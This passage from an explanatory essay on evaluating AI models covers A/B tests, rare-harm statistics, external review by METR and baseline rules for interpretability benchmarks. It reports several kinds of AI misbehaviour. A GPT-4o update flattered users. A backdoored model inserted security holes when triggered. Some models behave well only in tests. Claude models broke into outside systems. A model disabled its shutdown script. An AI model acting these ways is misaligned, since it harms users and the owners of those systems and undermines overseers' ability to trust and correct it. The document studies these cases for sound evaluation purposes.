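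These results are probably too favourable to logged data. Krauth and colleagues built their logs from randomly chosen pairs of users and items, whereas a real log over-represents whatever the old recommender and the front page showed. That bias may have made the swissinfo.ch test misleading. Krauth and colleagues treat failure in a simulation as strong evidence against a recommender and success as weak evidence for it.

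### How many users a live test needs

After the first live test, Peska used its results to predict which of the 800 variants would get the most clicks, and ran a second test against the earlier winner. The predicted variant had a click-through rate of 0.69%, against 0.64% for the earlier winner, and the difference was not significant. A common rule for planning A/B tests shows why:

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

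Here n is the number of users in each group, p is the average rate, and d is the difference to detect. The difference between two measured rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, d must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d², where 16 is 2 × 2.8² rounded.

To detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% in the share of users who click, a company needs 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001², or 760,000, users in each group. Detecting a rise to 6% would take only about 7,600, because a difference ten times as large needs a hundredth of the users. The travel agency's second test needed about 420,000 recommendations, rather than users, per version. Its first test had shown about 130,000 recommendations in a month across all 12 versions, so at that rate comparing just two versions would have taken more than six months.

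Large companies have enough users for such tests, but Hidasi and Czapp, who work for a recommendation company, say the tests still take weeks or months, and cost money because some users get the worse system. Because the systems are proprietary, outsiders can't repeat the tests or check how a company set them up. A published A/B result is better evidence about users than a score on logged data, but readers can check much less of it.

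### When users preferred a worse model

AI companies also use A/B tests, and one contributed to OpenAI's release of a bad update. In April 2025 the company changed GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

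OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. Scores on fixed test sets generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update.

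The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

Adding more users to the A/B test would not have helped, because the error was systematic. People probably preferred the new answers when they read them, and the test correctly detected this. The test measured approval, which is a poor guide to safety when a model's fault is telling people what they want to hear.

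The test was also not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the A/B test counted such ratings too, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened another that had limited sycophancy, but it calls this an early assessment. It published no figures from the test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much the ratings contributed.

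Live use did reveal the sycophancy within days, once OpenAI was monitoring early usage and feedback from all users. The company has since promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to its testers' judgment. That seems right, though a tester's vague unease will often be a false alarm. Measuring sycophancy in the original A/B test would have shown whether the testers' unease was justified, while exposing far fewer people.

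### What a clean record shows about rare harm

Sycophancy was common enough to notice, but many of the harms that worry safety researchers are much rarer, and a test may not produce a single case.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 independent trials of a model and sees no harmful events. If the true rate of harmful events is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 10,000, so the company can't rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 harmful events. In general, when no trial produces a harmful event, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate. To show that a model causes fewer than one harmful event in a billion uses, the company would need about three billion trials without one.

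Comparing two versions of a model is also hard. Suppose an update doubles the share of users who come to serious harm, from one in a million to two in a million. By the formula for A/B tests, the company would need 24 million users in each group to detect the change. About 24 more people would come to serious harm in the group with the update than in the other.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, and in safety tests they seldom are. The company might have run 50 scenarios 200 times each to reach 10,000 trials. If each scenario either always leads to harm or never does, the repetitions add no information. The company then has only 50 independent trials, and it can rule out only harm rates above about 6% of scenarios, instead of 0.03%.

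The calculation is less reliable for deliberate harm, because someone chooses when it happens. A million clean trials of the backdoored model with 2023 in the prompt would not have revealed that it inserted security holes when the year in the prompt was 2024. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly, and a model that recognises tests may behave well only in them. In both cases, the rate of harm in use can be far higher than the upper bound calculated from the test.

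Harm can also appear after a test ends. A lonely user may take months to become dependent on a chatbot, and a flaw that an agent leaves in a company's software may do no damage until someone exploits it, so a two-week test would record both cases as successes.

Real incidents show the same clustering. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened in tests built by one partner. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The average rate of four cases in about 481 million transcripts doesn't predict what will happen in the next misconfigured test.

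### When a live test would be wrong

A company that tests two page layouts usually doesn't know which is better, and the users who get the worse one lose very little. But if a company suspects that a version of its chatbot encourages delusions, an A/B test can confirm this only by letting some users come to harm, and few of them will have knowingly agreed to that. The people at risk may not be users at all, as with the owners of the systems that Claude broke into.

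Live tests are easier to defend when the company doesn't know which version is safer, such as when it compares an existing safeguard with a new one. Doctors accept similar uncertainty as a reason to run a randomised trial. Medical trials also have informed consent and rules for stopping early, and a live test of a safeguard should have both if it could cause serious harm.

Investigators can attribute some harms to a model without a comparison group. If a log shows a model breaking into a company's network, for example, they can trace the damage to the model. A randomised comparison matters more when the harm also happens without AI, as with users who have a mental health crisis, but an experiment would be hardest to justify in these cases.

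### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose each stage has ten times as many uses as the one before. After 10,000 uses without a harmful event, the company still can't rule out a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, so the next 100,000 uses could cause about 30 harmful events. If those uses cause none, the limit falls to 3 in 100,000, and the next million uses could again cause about 30. If the company went straight from 10,000 uses to a billion, those uses could cause about 300,000 harmful events.

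This simple precaution has a large benefit, but only if someone notices the harm before the next stage begins. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect an early stage, and the update passed it because nobody was measuring sycophancy. The company has also proposed an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch and report problems. Volunteers have at least agreed to take part, though they may be more sceptical than the people a flattering model would hurt most.

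Monitoring continues after release, when there are enough uses for rare events to appear. It has the same weakness as pooling in search, where a document that nobody judged counts as not relevant. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts by first scanning for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Anyone who concludes that there were only four serious incidents has to assume that the other 98% contained none.

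The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. This check resembles the first Cranfield experiment, in which a search succeeded if it found a document the experimenters already knew. But incidents that people have already found may be easier to find than the rest. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set only while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator.

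Safeguards can also be off for a long time without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. A company that counts alarms would have seen none from those chats, and might have taken that as evidence that the chats were safe.

### Outside access to internal results

Outsiders can't repeat tests inside a company, so the most practical check is to let some of them examine the evidence. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, was the outside evaluator in Anthropic's search. It has also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

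Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's first verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They attributed little of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

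This was a light review in which Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report, not the systems or data behind it. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Readers therefore have the reviewers' full conclusions without all the evidence for them. In search, a second assessor can judge the same documents, which is how NIST found out how much assessors disagree. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge the withheld examples a second time.

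In November METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This helps readers see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

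Evaluators who depend on a company for access might simply agree with it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can end its access at any time, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), the METR team that received near-employee access to Anthropic in October had six people.

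Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but METR has disagreed with the company more than once. METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because one of the report's surveys had too small a sample. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Criticism from an evaluator with friendly ties to a company is quite convincing, more so than its reassurance, particularly when the evidence is secret.

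Publishing more of the evidence would reduce the need for trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that readers should be able to form their own view from an evaluator's report, which would also let them tell which evaluators are competent. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents, accepts that some secrets will remain, and METR did not publish its prompts or code from that investigation. She also thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most are too vague to prove or disprove.

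An evaluator can also examine several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they use internally. The study is closer to how search researchers work, since one group of assessors looked at several systems over the same month. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

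### Shared live-test platforms

Search and recommender researchers partly made up for their lack of users by testing their systems on other organizations' users. Nanne's *An offline analysis of the CLEF NEWSREEL evaluation* describes a series of contests that began in 2014 with Plista, a company that supplies recommendations to online publishers. Research teams connected their systems to Plista's platform, and the systems had to return recommendations in real time when a reader opened a news page. Teams could also work with recorded data, which let researchers compare the two kinds of test. Garcin and Faltings built a similar tool for a newspaper's website, described in *PEN recsys*. In 2016 and 2017, TREC ran the OpenSearch task with the users of academic search engines.

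These platforms let outsiders get results from live users without controlling a whole site. They depended on the goodwill of a company or publisher, and most researchers still have no such access. Bauer, Fröbe and colleagues, in *Overcoming Methodological Challenges in Information Retrieval and Recommender Systems*, count this lack of access among the reasons both fields rely so heavily on scores from fixed data.

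An AI company could offer something similar for monitors. Outside teams would submit detectors for prompt injection or other misuse, and the company would run them on a copy of its live traffic, where they couldn't block anything or otherwise affect users. The conversations could stay on the company's computers, which matters because they are much more private than clicks on news stories. The company would tell each team how many alarms its detector raised, and its staff would check a sample of them.

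Such a platform would be good at measuring false alarms, which are common enough to count and which fixed tests may badly underestimate. DeAction, for example, raised many false alarms on harmless test pages, but only ordinary traffic could show how often such a defence would interrupt people's real work. The platform would be much worse at measuring missed attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contains. Researchers could plant their own attacks in the copied traffic and count how many each detector finds. But they could plant only attacks they had thought of, so the platform could not replace adaptive tests.

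## Baseline rules that interpretability and safety benchmarks could adopt

Most of the misleading comparisons in search and recommendation arose because researchers chose their own baselines and how much to tune them. Benchmark organisers can remove some of those choices by making a baseline mandatory, which can mean three different things.

The weakest option is to *ship* the baseline, which means the organisers publish its code, settings and score with the benchmark, but researchers don't have to use them. Under a *reporting rule*, anyone who publishes a result on the benchmark must also report the baseline's score. Under an *acceptance rule*, a conference or leaderboard rejects submissions that don't include the comparison with the baseline.

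Releasing strong baselines without requiring their use has worked poorly in search, where Armstrong and colleagues found that researchers made little use of free, competitive systems such as Terrier. They argued that even a significant improvement on a poor baseline should not in itself merit publication. A milder rule would require researchers to compare their method with a strong baseline but let them publish even if it lost. Nine rules of this milder kind would cover most of the problems that search and recommender researchers ran into, and a few specific to AI.

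### Tuned baselines and equal effort

If a benchmark's organisers tune and run the baselines, every paper can compare its method with the same scores, and only one group has to do the tuning properly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) did much of this for SAEs in *SAEBench*. They trained and released more than 200 SAEs for others to compare with, covering seven designs, three sizes and a wide range of sparsity (how many features are active at a time).

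This takes a lot of computation. SAEBench's tests are meant to take one to two hours per SAE, so scoring 200 SAEs would take 200 to 400 hours, not counting training. Search methods are easier to run in bulk. Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues (2023), in *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform*, ran 50 standard methods on 32 tasks in under a week, on a cluster with 1,620 CPU cores and 24 GPUs.

Organisers can't be experts in every method, though, and a badly tuned official baseline would mislead far more people than a badly tuned private one. AxBench's poor choice of SAE features shows that official baselines can have this problem. The best safeguard is to let anyone submit better settings for an old method, chosen without the test data, and to replace the official score if the improvement is confirmed. This would also give researchers a reason to improve old methods. With that safeguard,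 organisers should ship tuned baselines with every new benchmark.

A tuned official baseline helps less if a team spends months on its own method, so researchers should also put equal effort into tuning old and new methods. Even careful studies can fail to do this. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues gave all their language-model auditors the same prompts, but they also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 variants of an auditor that used the model's internals. The agent developed these variants on the car-purchase scenario. In the other scenarios, the final auditor predicted 80.6% of answers correctly, compared with 79.2% for RelP, a gain well within the margin of error. The paper reports no similar search for an auditor given only the model's answers.

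Trying more variants also raises the best score by chance. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good variants of its method, and each score has a standard deviation of one point. The best will score about 1.9 points above their average, while a baseline that the team ran once gets no advantage from chance. The team can remove this advantage by choosing a variant on validation data and running only that one on the test set.

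Requiring researchers to report their tuning effort makes more sense here than making equal effort a condition of acceptance, because equal effort is hard to define. Ten settings may cover everything worth trying in one method but only a small part of another, and a count of settings leaves out years of experience with a method. Researchers can easily report how many settings they tried, over what ranges and with how much compute. If a paper reports 78 variants of the new method and one of the baseline, readers can see that the tuning was uneven. The main drawback is that tuning the baseline takes extra compute, which could double the total used for tuning.

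### Random controls and black-box rivals

A random control takes little compute in some benchmarks. For MIB's circuits, Mueller and colleagues gave every connection in a model a random importance score between -1 and 1, built circuits from the highest-scoring connections, and averaged the results of three draws. A random control for SAEs takes more compute because it needs its own training run.

Controls matter more as methods become more flexible. In the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, a public competition based on MIB, one team used a small neural network to help find where a model stores an intermediate result. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that this raised the score for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70. But they warn that such a method may be expressive enough to learn the result itself instead of finding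 it in the model. A useful control would be to shuffle the countries among the cities and train again. If the method could still make the model give the shuffled answers, the original score of 70 would be weak evidence of what the model had stored.

Leaderboards could reasonably refuse entries without a random control where one takes minutes to run. Researchers might object that no single control is truly random, since an SAE with a frozen decoder still learns a great deal. That is a good reason for organisers to specify the control and explain what it can still learn, rather than leave it out.

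Benchmarks should also compare white-box tools with the best available black-box method on the same budget. The organisers have to decide what the budget covers. Pando counted questions, while AuditBench counted only what the investigator wrote. Money is often the fairest measure. If an SAE tool costs $40 per audit, the black-box method may spend $40 on extra questions. But if a company lets an auditor ask only 1,000 questions, the budget should count questions.

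Someone also has to build a good rival, and that takes work, as the scaffolded tools in AuditBench show.

Developers of white-box tools can object, with good reason, that a tool that loses now could be the only one that works later, because today's models often reveal a planted behaviour under questioning but a more capable model might not. A reporting rule would not stop anyone from developing such a tool. Organisers can also create the harder condition today, as Zhong and colleagues did with models that give misleading reasons. A tool meant for models that hide things should at least beat the baselines in that condition.

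### Differences that exceed the noise

A higher score should count as an improvement only if the difference is larger than the benchmark's measured noise. Chanin calculated such thresholds for SAEBench, and other organisers could do the same with a few repeated runs.

It is not enough to give a margin of error for each score. With models that gave no explanation, Pando's auditor with plain gradients scored 77.9%, with a 90% margin of 2.2 points either way. The auditor with only the ten examples scored 75.0%, with a margin of 2.3. If the two errors were independent, the margin for the difference would be

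√(2.2² + 2.3²) = 3.2

and the lead of 2.9 points would not count. But both auditors worked on the same 240 models, and a complicated rule lowers both scores. The auditor with ten examples scored 94.4% on rules with one fact and 57.2% on rules with four, and the gradient auditor's scores fell in the same way. If r is the correlation between the two auditors' scores across models, the margin becomes

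√(2.2² + 2.3² − 2r × 2.2 × 2.3)

With r = 0.8, this is only 1.4 points, and the same 2.9-point lead would be convincing. Organisers should therefore publish a threshold for the difference between two methods on the same items.

Benchmarks with small test sets need a large threshold for counting a lead as an improvement. MIB's private test set has only 50 multiple-choice questions about colours. If a method succeeds on 80% of 50 independent questions, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. In the shared task, the small neural network scored 81 at finding the answer's position in Llama-3.1, compared with 77 for the best baseline. The comparison used the same questions and averaged over layers, so the true margin may be smaller than 11 points, but readers can't judge the 4-point lead without knowing that margin.

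A strict threshold could also hide real progress. Ten changes that each add one point would together add ten, but none would meet a three-point threshold. Organisers can reduce this risk by using more test items and comparing the latest version of a method with a much older one. The threshold should apply only to whether researchers may call a result an improvement. If papers had to meet it to be published, small real gains would never accumulate.

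### Adaptive, hidden and renewed tests

The most important rule for testing a defence is that someone who knows how it works should try to break it. Researchers should report how many attempts the attacker had for each case, how many times the attacker queried the system, what the attack cost and what the attacker knew. Such adaptive attacks take far more computing than a fixed test, which is why He and colleagues ran theirs on 40 cases instead of 420.

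Adaptive results also depend on the attacker's skill, and publishing successful attacks may help criminals. Organisers can partly control for skill by running the same automated attacker, with the same limits, against every defence. To avoid helping criminals, they can publish the success rate and the effort required immediately, but withhold the attacks until developers have had time to respond. The strongest reason for an acceptance rule is that a leaderboard for defences that accepted only fixed-attack results could easily rank a weak defence first. SnapGuard, for example, stopped most fixed attacks but few adaptive ones.

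Keeping some items hidden guards against a different error, which is unintentionally fitting a method to the test. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools, but also count those models in AuditBench's results. One of the 12 is biased against AI regulation, and the SAE tool helped the investigator find that bias. The effect may be small, because the researchers adjusted their tools by checking whether the output contained useful clues rather than by maximising the success rate. Still, results from the other 44 models alone would be better evidence that a tool works on unfamiliar models.

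Outsiders can't check hidden test items for mistakes, and every score the organisers return reveals a little about them. A team that submits 20 variants and keeps the best inflates its score through luck, just as it would by tuning on public test data. According to Fröbe and colleagues, Lin and others advised in 2022 that results and system descriptions should stay private while submissions are open. Organisers can also limit the number of entries and publish old items when they replace them so that others can look for errors. Testing a commercial model requires sending the hidden questions to the company's computers, so those items may be safe to use for only one round.

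Baselines need replacing too. As models get better at following instructions, results from an old prompt on an old model understate what prompting can do. Organisers could rerun all baselines once a year, and sooner after a major new model. However, old software soon stops working. Fröbe and colleagues describe a project that archived seven search systems in 2015. Four years later, only one gave the same results without repairs, and researchers fixed two more by hand.

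A changing baseline also makes old and new papers harder to compare, and it seems unfair to a student whose method beat the March baseline but loses to the April one. Organisers can avoid most of these problems by dating each version of the baseline and judging a paper against the version that was current when it was submitted. A leaderboard can then compare the student's method with both baselines.

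### Disclosure by companies

When a company reports a result, it should say what it compared its system with, who tuned the baseline, how many attempts each side had, and whether it left out any other comparisons it ran. This takes almost no extra work, because the company already has the information.

Publishing details about safeguards can sometimes help attackers and rivals, but a company can report that a tuned prompt scored 70% without publishing the prompt. It can also list what it has withheld, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic's research. Outsiders still couldn't check the numbers, so an independent evaluator should confirm at least the most important comparison. Benchmark organisers can't require this confirmation in a company's own safety report, but they can refuse to list results that lack it.

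### One submission under the rules

Suppose a team submits a white-box tool that correctly predicts a model's yes-or-no decisions 71% of the time. The team compares it with a prompt that someone wrote in an afternoon, which is right 65% of the time. The benchmark's noise threshold is 3 points, so the tool's 6-point lead looks real.

The team tried 20 settings of its tool, so the organisers try 20 versions of the prompt on validation data, within the same budget. The best version scores 70% on the test. The organisers also run the tool with its features shuffled at random.

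| Compared with | Score | Lead of the tool, at 71% | Larger than 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned prompt | 65% | 6 points | Yes |
| Tuned prompt, same budget | 70% | 1 point | No |
| Tool with shuffled features | 62% | 9 points | Yes |

The random control shows that the tool extracts something real from the model. But five of the six points in the original comparison came from the weak prompt, and the team can't claim that its tool beats prompting.

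A lead below the threshold also doesn't show that the tool is no better than the prompt. With a threshold of 3 points, a measured lead of 1 point is compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for the prompt to a 4-point advantage for the tool. At scores around 70%, a test needs about 1,800 independent questions to reach a threshold of 3 points. A threshold of 1 point would take nine times as many, or about 16,000.

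On the hidden items, the tool gets 69% and the tuned prompt gets 70%, so the tool no longer has its small lead. The team then gives the auditor both the prompt and the tool's output, which raises the score on the hidden items to 75%. This 5-point gain over the prompt alone is larger than the threshold and a much more useful finding than the original paper's. The rule about adaptive attacks doesn't apply because the tool isn't a defence.

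If the organisers had only supplied the tuned prompt, the team could have ignored it and published 71% against 65%. Under a reporting rule, the paper would have to include the tuned prompt's 70%, and reviewers would probably ask about it. An acceptance rule would keep the tool off the leaderboard until the team had run the comparison, but the tool could then be listed even if it lost.

### What four benchmarks already do

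None of the four main interpretability benchmarks discussed so far tests a defence or reports on a company's product, so seven rules remain to check.

| Rule | SAEBench | MIB | AuditBench | Pando |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers tune and run baselines | Trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs | Ran them, but did not tune exhaustively | Ran 13 tool configurations, with 12 models for development | Ran 18 auditors |
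| Equal tuning effort | Advises comparable baselines | Supplies validation data | Shared development models | Same prompts, but an extra search for a white-box auditor |
| Random control | Not among the seven designs | Yes, for circuits | Not among the 13 configurations | Not in the main results |
| Black-box rival on the same budget | Does not apply, since it compares SAEs | Does not apply, since all methods use internals | Has black-box rivals, with unequal budgets | Yes, the same ten questions |
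| Measured noise | Chanin measured it later | Not in the main results | 16 runs per model and configuration | 90% intervals for each score |
| Hidden items | No | Yes | No | No |
| Scheduled renewal of baselines | No | Open leaderboard, but no schedule | No | No |

Of these benchmarks, only MIB has a private test set, and the names in that set's name-completion task don't appear in the public data. Pando has the fairest budget. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. For example, AuditBench could add a fake SAE tool that lists randomly chosen features. Testing it would take 896 audits (16 for each of 56 models), the same as any other tool.

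Karvonen and colleagues wanted every SAEBench score to be exactly reproducible. That is a sensible aim, but achieving it with a fixed random seed only hides the noise that Chanin found by changing the seed. Karvonen and colleagues also say that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which they kept to cover a broad range of abilities. On such a task, the best SAE may still be worse than a method missing from the ranking, so the ranking should include the simpler baseline.

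### Who could enforce the rules

In each yearly round of TREC, participants submitted their results before the judgments existed, and the organisers scored everyone in the same way. The organisers had no such authority over later papers. Once the judgments were public, researchers could compare a new method with any baseline they liked. Armstrong and colleagues' survey of weak baselines covers this later use of the judgments.

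Armstrong and colleagues created evaluatIR, a public database where researchers could compare their results with many earlier ones. Reviewers could use it to check a paper's claims, and the field could use it to track progress over the years. But researchers had little reason to take part. Armstrong and colleagues admitted that few new methods seemed competitive with established systems, so papers describing them would be "at risk of summary rejection". Fröbe and colleagues, quoting Lin, report that evaluatIR "never gained traction" and that several similar efforts also failed. Leaderboards for single tasks have done better. One for search in many languages received 25 submissions in a week, perhaps because people entered to compete, whereas researchers who used evaluatIR mostly risked showing that their methods were weak.

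A platform that runs submitted software doesn't depend on researchers to choose a fair comparison. Fröbe and colleagues built one where teams submit a program instead of a list of results. The organisers run the program on hidden data without an internet connection, and can later run it on other data or use it as a baseline. An earlier attempt to get search researchers to package their systems in a standard format produced 17 systems but did not catch on. The newer approach has had a better start. In two language-processing contests in 2023, 71 of 170 registered teams submitted software, which produced 647 runs.

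This could work well for interpretability methods that use small open models. It would be much harder for leading commercial models, because companies won't hand over the weights and few organisers could afford to run them.

The BlackboxNLP shared task gives some idea of how a competition would work in interpretability. Four teams entered ten methods, and the organisers scored them on MIB's private test set. Several entries built on the strong official baselines, for example by averaging the scores of three existing methods. The best entries improved on the baselines in several comparisons, though the winner depended on the measure.

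Teams could choose which models and tasks to enter. The averaging methods have results for only 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task, and no new method has a score on the one model whose circuit the organisers know. Some submissions did clearly worse than the strongest baselines, although Arad and colleagues say that all of them did about as well or better. On the name-completion task with one small model, where a perfect score is zero, one entry scored 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best baseline and 0.72 for random circuits. Arad and colleagues suggest that limits on computing may explain the missing results, but they did not compare how much computing each method needed. A leaderboard that required results for every combination might exclude small teams unless the organisers ran the methods for them.

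Conferences could reach many more papers. The main recommender conference has encouraged better practice since 2020 through its reproducibility track, which Said and Bellogín examined. The track accepted 2 papers in its first year, 22 in 2025 and 51 overall. Much of the growth came after 2023, when the organisers began to accept new datasets, software and surveys. Only 17 papers set out to reproduce a single earlier study. In 2026 the organisers narrowed the track again and now expect reproduction papers to offer new insights beyond a rerun.

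The track has improved documentation, but 29 of its 50 papers about recommenders don't say how the researchers split their data into training and test sets. Some of the 29 may not have needed a split because they present a dataset or a tool, but only 16 papers were of that kind. The track's papers also use the same few datasets and algorithms as the rest of the field. A separate track rewards people who check others' work, but it doesn't require anything of the papers they check.

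Leaderboard organisers are the best people to enforce acceptance rules, because they control the scoring and can apply the same conditions to everyone. Conferences are better placed to enforce reporting rules, because reviewers can't repeat a team's experiments but can look up an official baseline score in a minute. A rule for all submissions would also solve the problem Lin described, in which a researcher who alone adopts a higher standard publishes less than rivals.

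### Whether compulsory comparisons would narrow research

Some interpretability researchers already favour a version of these rules, called *pragmatic interpretability*. They start with a concrete task that bears on safety, and try prompting, reading the model's written reasoning and simple probes before any complicated method. In one case, a model solving maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations. These researchers also point out that much of the work on SAEs over the years aimed at better reconstruction, and that they learned more about what SAEs were good for once they tried them on concrete tasks.

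The main worry about this approach is that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and they had no benchmark to beat. If reviewers expected every interpretability paper to outperform a prompting baseline, researchers would have a strong incentive to choose questions with easily scored answers instead of looking for concepts nobody has thought of, which is harder to score.

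The history of SAEs supports this worry in one respect. Matryoshka, the best design in SAEBench, did slightly worse than others on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity but came first on five of the eight measures that Karvonen and colleagues used. A leaderboard that required a win on reconstruction would have excluded it. Even that success is uncertain, because Chanin later advised researchers not to use two of the five measures. Recommender research provides a milder warning, since its reproducibility papers mostly repeated established choices of data and methods. Mueller and colleagues anticipated this problem in MIB and chose two of its four tasks because researchers had hardly studied them.

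These are good arguments against requiring researchers to beat a baseline, but weaker ones against requiring them to report the comparison. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. The pragmatic camp accepts exploratory work if researchers set a time limit and eventually test what they find. It also holds that a paper offering a better method needs baselines, while one explaining something about a model needs a prediction that could turn out wrong.

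The rules could follow the same distinction between claims that a method works better and exploratory findings. Anyone who claims that a tool detects lies better than existing ones should have to compare it with a tuned prompt and a simple probe. Someone who reports an unexpected structure inside a model shouldn't need those comparisons, though a random control would still be useful, because sparse autoencoders with random components also produce features that look meaningful. Some researchers would no doubt relabel a method as exploratory after it lost the comparison, but they would then have to give up the claim that it works better.
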